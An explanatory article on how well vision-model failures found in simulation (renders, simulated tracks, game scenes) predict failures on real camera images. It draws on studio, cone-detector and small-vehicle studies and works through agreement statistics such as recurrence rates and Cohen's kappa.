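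The photographs must not come from the detector's training set, and they should show different encounters. Neighbouring frames of one drive show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a car in one will often miss it in the next. With m frames per encounter and a correlation of ρ between their results, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many photographs. With ten frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the minimum rises from 25 photographs to about 138, which requires 14 encounters.

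## The same scene in simulation and in front of a real camera

Photographs found by searching recordings rarely match a simulated scene in every detail, so some researchers have copied a real place in simulation. They rendered an object in a virtual room, photographed the same object in the same position in the real room, and checked whether a model that failed on the render also failed on the photograph. Others drove a small vehicle around a track and repeated the drive in a simulated copy of the track.

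Two experiments, neither of which used a car detector, conflict on whether failures in simulation recur in front of a real camera. In one, which used household objects, at least about 70% of the failures on renders recurred on photographs. In the other, a small camera-driven vehicle failed every simulated run of one scenario but completed every real run of it.

### Household objects in a copied studio

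*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents software that renders 3D models in many poses and settings and records where a vision model fails. The software works with detectors, but the paper's experiments tested only a classifier, ResNet-18.

The researchers built a virtual copy of a real studio to find out whether the failures were specific to renders. They reproduced its shapes and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a detailed panorama. They took 3D models of the objects, which included a bowl, a mug, a hammer and a drill, from a public collection or made them by scanning. Scanning can't capture how metal reflects light and tends to record reflections as part of an object's colour, so they adjusted the surfaces by hand.

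For each object, the researchers selected ten renders, five that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong. They put the real object in roughly the same position and used a phone app to lay a translucent copy of the render over the live camera image. They moved the object until it lined up with the render, then took the photograph.

ResNet-18 was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of the pairs. Since half of the renders were failures, pure chance would give an agreement of 50%, whatever share p of the photographs the classifier got right:

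0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

The 85% agreement also means that at least 70% of the rendered failures recurred on photographs. With equal numbers of rendered successes and failures, the agreement is the average of the share of successes that recurred and the share of failures that recurred. That average is 85% if all the successes and 70% of the failures recurred, and if fewer successes recurred, more of the failures must have.

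This is good evidence that failures on careful renders are often real. But renders can still miss most of the real failures, because classifiers fail on far fewer than half of the scenes in an ordinary test. Suppose a classifier fails on 50 of 1,000 renders, and 85% of both its failures and its successes recur on photographs. About 43 of the 50 failures would recur, but the classifier would also fail on photographs of about 143 of the other 950 scenes. The renders would therefore reveal only about 23% of the real failures.

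Simulations and photographs agreed less reliably for metallic objects such as the hammer and drill than for the bowl, mug and sandal. Cars have glossy paint, metal trim and glass, so they may be among the harder objects to simulate accurately. All the photographs also came from one studio, and the background can greatly affect accuracy. In a separate test on renders, ResNet-18's average accuracy was five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard.

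The same paper shows why it's risky to judge the realism of renders by average accuracy alone. ResNet-18 recognised a bowl in 17.5% of simple renders on a white background and in 84.0% of ImageNet's bowl photographs. For a mug, the figures were 13.4% and 42.0%. Yet the bowl and mug were among the objects with the more reliable agreement in the studio. ImageNet's photographs show other bowls and mugs in other places, which probably explains much of the difference.

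### A detector tested on matching cones

In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) trained and tested the detector YOLOv5 on red and green 3.8-centimetre cones that marked a path for a small self-driving vehicle in a laboratory. Cones are much simpler than cars, but the detector's output has the same form as a car detector's and can be scored by IoU.

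The vehicle drove an S-shaped path while a motion-capture system recorded its position. Elmquist and colleagues placed virtual cones at the measured positions in a copy of the laboratory and moved a virtual camera along the recorded path. They copied the distortion of the real lens but left out noise, blur and indirect light. The simulated images nearly matched the real ones. Errors in the measured positions, the lens settings and the 3D models caused small differences.

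Elmquist and colleagues compared simulations that differed only in the camera's pose, by about 1 centimetre and 1 degree. They found a larger difference when they compared IoU cone by cone than when they compared the overall spread of IoU values. A detector's outputs on paired images can therefore disagree somewhat even when both images come from the same simulator.

For this reason, they compared groups of similar cones. Their software cuts out a patch of 120 by 120 pixels around a cone and looks for other patches, real and simulated, with a similar arrangement of true boxes. Two patches count as similar if their true boxes, taken together, have an IoU of at least 0.8. The software then collects the detector's IoU for each similar cone and calculates the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated values. For groups of equal size, this means sorting both lists and averaging the differences:

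| Rank | IoU on real cones | IoU on simulated cones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 (missed) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

In this invented example, the distance is 0.70 / 3, or 0.23. The detectors in the study had an average IoU of around 0.8, so a distance of 0.08 would be about a tenth of their normal performance.

Elmquist and colleagues trained one version of YOLOv5 only on real images and another only on simulated ones. The version trained on real images performed almost the same in the real laboratory and its simulated copy, while the other version's performance differed greatly between the two. They concluded that testing the detector trained on real images in this simulation was nearly equivalent to testing it on real images.

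That is encouraging for car makers, who can train a detector on photographs and use simulation only to test it. It also fits the control test by Alcorn and colleagues, in which a network trained on photographs recognised ordinary renders about as well as real pictures. The result is less encouraging for the experiments in Grand Theft Auto V, where SqueezeDet learned from game images. A detector trained that way may fail on photographs in so many additional ways that its failures in the game poorly predict its failures on the road.

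The method can compare only cones that have a similar counterpart. When Elmquist and colleagues split the laboratory images into smaller sets, only about half of the cones in a real set had a match in a simulated one, compared with about 60% between two sets of the same kind. In a hallway where they had not paired the images, the more complex arrangements tended to lack a match. The method is therefore least informative about crowded scenes, where the Scenic search of labelled photographs was also limited.

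Comparing groups also hides which cones the detector missed and why. If it missed two of ten similar cones in each world and its IoU values were otherwise the same, the distance would be zero, even if it missed the real cones because of glare and the simulated ones because of a dark wall behind them.

### Equal scores, different failures

Average scores for cars have the same problem. Suppose a tester has 100 paired scenes with one car each. The detector misses the car in 20 renders and in 20 photographs, so its recall is 80% on both. But it misses the car in both images of only five pairs:

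| | Missed in the photograph | Found in the photograph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the render | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Found in the render | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Two figures describe how useful the simulation was:

share of synthetic failures that recur = 5 / 20 = 25%

share of real failures that simulation found = 5 / 20 = 25%

The simulation produced 15 false alarms and missed 15 real failures. Recall made the two look like a perfect match only because the detector failed 20 times in simulation and 20 times with the real camera.

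The detector had the same result on both images in 70 of the 100 pairs, which sounds respectable. However, two unrelated sets of results with 20% failures each would agree on

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%

of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Here it is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. In practical terms, the detector missed the car in 25% of the photographs whose render it had failed on, and in 19% of the others. A failure in simulation was hardly a warning at all.

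Agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. If, across 1,000 pairs, a detector fails on ten renders and on the photographs from ten other pairs, its two results agree for 98% of the pairs, although none of the real failures showed up in simulation.

The table below adds three more invented cases, each with 100 pairs:

| Case | Synthetic failures | Real failures | Shared | Agreement | Synthetic failures that recur | Real failures found |
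|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20 | 20 | 5 | 70% | 25% | 25% |
| Good match | 20 | 20 | 15 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Simulator too hard | 40 | 10 | 8 | 66% | 20% | 80% |
| Simulator too easy | 5 | 20 | 4 | 83% | 80% | 20% |

The simulator that is too easy agrees with the real camera much better than the one that is too hard, and four of the five failures it shows are real, but it misses 16 of the 20 real failures. A tester looking for dangerous scenes would probably prefer the harder simulator and accept having to check 32 false alarms. A tester with time to stage only a few scenes might prefer the easier one.

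A hundred pairs also leave a lot of uncertainty. With five of 20 failures recurring, the 95% confidence interval for the true recurrence rate is about 9% to 49%.

The tester also needs to know how often the detector's failures recur between real photographs of the same scene. If the tester photographs every scene twice, moving the camera slightly, and 14 of the 20 failures in the first set recur in the second, then a second set of real photographs reproduces only 70% of the failures. A simulation that reproduces 65% therefore performs very well.

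When a scene has several cars, the tester should fill in the table car by car. Otherwise, if the detector misses the nearest car in the render and the farthest one in the photograph, both images may count as failures even though the detector missed different cars. Extra boxes are harder to match between the two images because they don't belong to a particular car. For faults like SqueezeDet's extra boxes on close cars, the tester could record whether each car has more than one box and compare the results between the images.

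Each image also needs its own ground truth. Even a careful synthetic copy can be slightly misaligned with the photograph, so a box that fits the car in the photograph may be too far off for the car in the render.

### Copies of recorded drives

Leclerc and colleagues lined up objects by hand, which would be slow for hundreds of street scenes. Rendering a copy of a recorded drive gives matching real and simulated scenes without any staging. The best-known example is Virtual KITTI, a collection of rendered copies of KITTI recordings. It appears in eight of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

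Newer methods reconstruct the drive from the recorded images. Zanjani and colleagues did this with clouds of coloured blobs to generate training data. A tester can render such a reconstruction from the original camera positions, run the detector on both the rendered and recorded images, and fill in the two-by-two table for thousands of cars. For a fair comparison, the tester builds the reconstruction from some of the recorded images and compares the detector's results on the others, so that the software can't simply reproduce images it was given.

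If a detector performed almost the same on real footage of a drive and on an unedited simulation of it, that would show that rendering does little harm there. It would be weaker evidence for an edited drive. If the tester turns a car sideways or moves it behind another, there is no real image of the new scene to compare with, and the software may have to estimate surfaces that the camera did not record. The tester would then need other evidence, such as a few scenes staged with real cars.

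The review also includes a study by Reway and others, who compared a camera-based detector's performance on simulated and real driving footage. Their measures included detection rates, precision and recall. These help check whether overall performance is similar, but they can match even when the detector misses different cars in the two sets of footage.

### A small vehicle on a real and a simulated track

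A detection error affects what a vehicle does next, and so which images its camera takes afterwards. To study this, researchers have to let the vehicle drive. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles and in a simulated copy of those tracks. (Lambertenghi and Stocco also worked on the 2026 review.)

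The study used two driving systems. In one, a neural network turned camera images directly into driving commands. It was trained on about 180,000 real images recorded in one of the two rooms. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and a separate program to plan a path around them. Both systems depended on how well the simulator reproduced sensor measurements, although neither contained a camera-based detector.

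The vehicle also drove in two in-between setups. In one, it moved through the real room while the driving system received fully simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software inserted rendered objects into real sensor data. A run counted as a failure if the vehicle hit an obstacle or left the lane:

| System and scenario | Real | Simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
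|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

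Across all rows, there were seven failures in 29 real runs and five in 29 simulated ones. The totals are fairly similar, but no row had failures in both the real and simulated runs. A tester who relied on the simulation would have tried to fix the camera system's handling of the bend, which worked on the real track, and would have missed both real problems.

The in-between setups help to explain this. On the bend, the camera system failed on simulated images even when the real vehicle did the driving, so unrealistic vehicle motion can't have been the main cause. The simulated images were also very different from the real ones. On a common measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 and mixed images 0.93.

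For the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues repeated the bend scenario but gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The vehicle then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. Errors in locating the obstacles had caused the real failures, and the simulated sensor was too clean to reproduce those errors.

The samples are small, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about other roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that their simulator is not fully photorealistic, which may have made the gap larger. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles, though to a different extent. So the study is good evidence that simulation can reverse a test result, but it doesn't establish how often a better simulator would do so.

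Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. This is promising, but most of each mixed image was real. In the unfamiliar room, the failures probably came from the background, which was real. In a test of a car detector, the rendered object would be the car, so an error in its paint or reflections could still cause a false alarm.

The camera version also lays the rendered object over the real picture, which would make it hard to show a virtual car partly hidden behind a real one. The depth-sensor version avoids this by keeping whichever surface is closer at each pixel. Camera tests of occlusion would need a similar step.

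Virtual objects are also difficult to position accurately. Lambertenghi and colleagues drew boxes around real obstacles and their virtual counterparts and calculated the IoU. It was 0.90 for a single obstacle 120 centimetres away, but only 0.29 for two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres, although the motion-capture system was accurate to less than a millimetre. They suspect lens distortion and calibration errors towards the edges of the image. In the two-obstacle case, a tester who used the real boxes to score detections of the virtual objects would have counted even perfect detections as misses.

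In 2020, Fremont and others specified scenarios in simulation and repeated matching ones with a real, full-size vehicle on a test track. According to the 2026 review, they compared the vehicle's paths and collisions. These matter more directly for safety than detection boxes do, but comparing them can't easily show whether a camera detector made the same mistake in simulation and on the track. The vehicle may miss a car for a moment and still brake in time, or detect it correctly and plan badly.

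### How researchers and companies judge the gap

Few studies check whether differences between simulated and real images change the result of a driving test. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 56 were about camera perception. Across all 235, 30 studies reported detection accuracy or rates, 27 reported average precision and 15 reported structural similarity. Only eight reported how often a system passed, failed or had to hand over control.

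The review sorts most of these measures into four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes. Sixty-one studies used measures from at least two groups, and three used all four. But measuring several things doesn't prove that one caused another. Better image quality may have no effect on driving, and a small delay may determine whether a car brakes in time.

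Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend new benchmarks that pair simulated and real runs, report every combination of pass and fail, and separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass limit. Separating borderline cases would also help when testing detectors. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.51 on the render and 0.49 on the photograph changes a detection into a miss, although the detector responded almost identically. A fall from 0.95 to 0.05 suggests a much more serious difference.

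Other researchers would currently struggle to count shared failures themselves, because 188 of the 235 studies report no publicly available code, data or other material.

Companies seem to treat simulation as one source of evidence among several. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. Nearly all described testing in stages, starting with models and software and later adding real hardware and vehicles. They used simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or dangerous situations. Two emphasised moving suitable tests into simulation because physical testing is expensive, slow and potentially dangerous.

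But the practitioners still considered physical testing necessary when sensor effects, delays or a realistic environment were central to the question. Song and colleagues list simulation fidelity among the recurring limits on confidence in test results. This suggests that companies would want real images before accepting that a camera detector is safe in some type of scene. The evidence is limited, because the interviews covered driving systems in general and the researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts.

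### When to believe a simulated failure

The best reason to take simulated failures seriously is that they can be informative without being completely reliable. In the studio test, a failure on the photograph was at least three times as likely after a failure on the render as after a success. (If 70% of rendered successes carried over to the photographs, all the rendered failures must have too, which gives photograph failure rates of 30% and 100%. If more of the successes carried over, the ratio is larger.) That makes simulated failures useful enough to justify checking a few false alarms, especially when the scene is too dangerous or rare to find by driving around.

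When a detector misses half-hidden cars in renders, the case that occlusion is the cause is stronger if the detector was trained on photographs, as in the cone experiment, and handles ordinary renders well. If it still misses them when the tester changes the car model, the background and the renderer, it probably has a problem with half-hidden cars.

The main argument against trusting simulated failures is that most don't come from careful copies of real places. Leclerc and colleagues scanned objects and rebuilt a room, whereas the cars and streets in Grand Theft Auto V have no exact real counterparts. SqueezeDet's trouble with the nearby PRANGER may depend on details of that 3D model, and no photograph can show whether it does. The small-vehicle study also shows that even a simulated copy of a real place can give wrong results if the images are poor enough.

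An active search makes this problem worse because it keeps the lowest-scoring scenes out of thousands, and a flaw in the renderer lowers a score just as a real difficulty does. The failures it finds may therefore recur less often in front of a real camera than failures from random scenes.

Simulated successes deserve even more caution because they usually outnumber the simulated failures. Even if only a small share of them would fail in front of a real camera, that share can include most of the real failures, as in the example with 1,000 renders.

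A tester with time to stage 60 scenes might therefore choose 30 failures and 30 successes at random from the simulated results. If 18 of the failures and three of the successes turn out to be failures in front of the camera, the recurrence rate is 60%, and 10% of the simulated successes were misleading. To estimate the share of real failures that the simulation found, the tester must weight both rates by how common failures and successes were in the full simulated test. If 5% of those scenes were failures, the share is

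(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 24%
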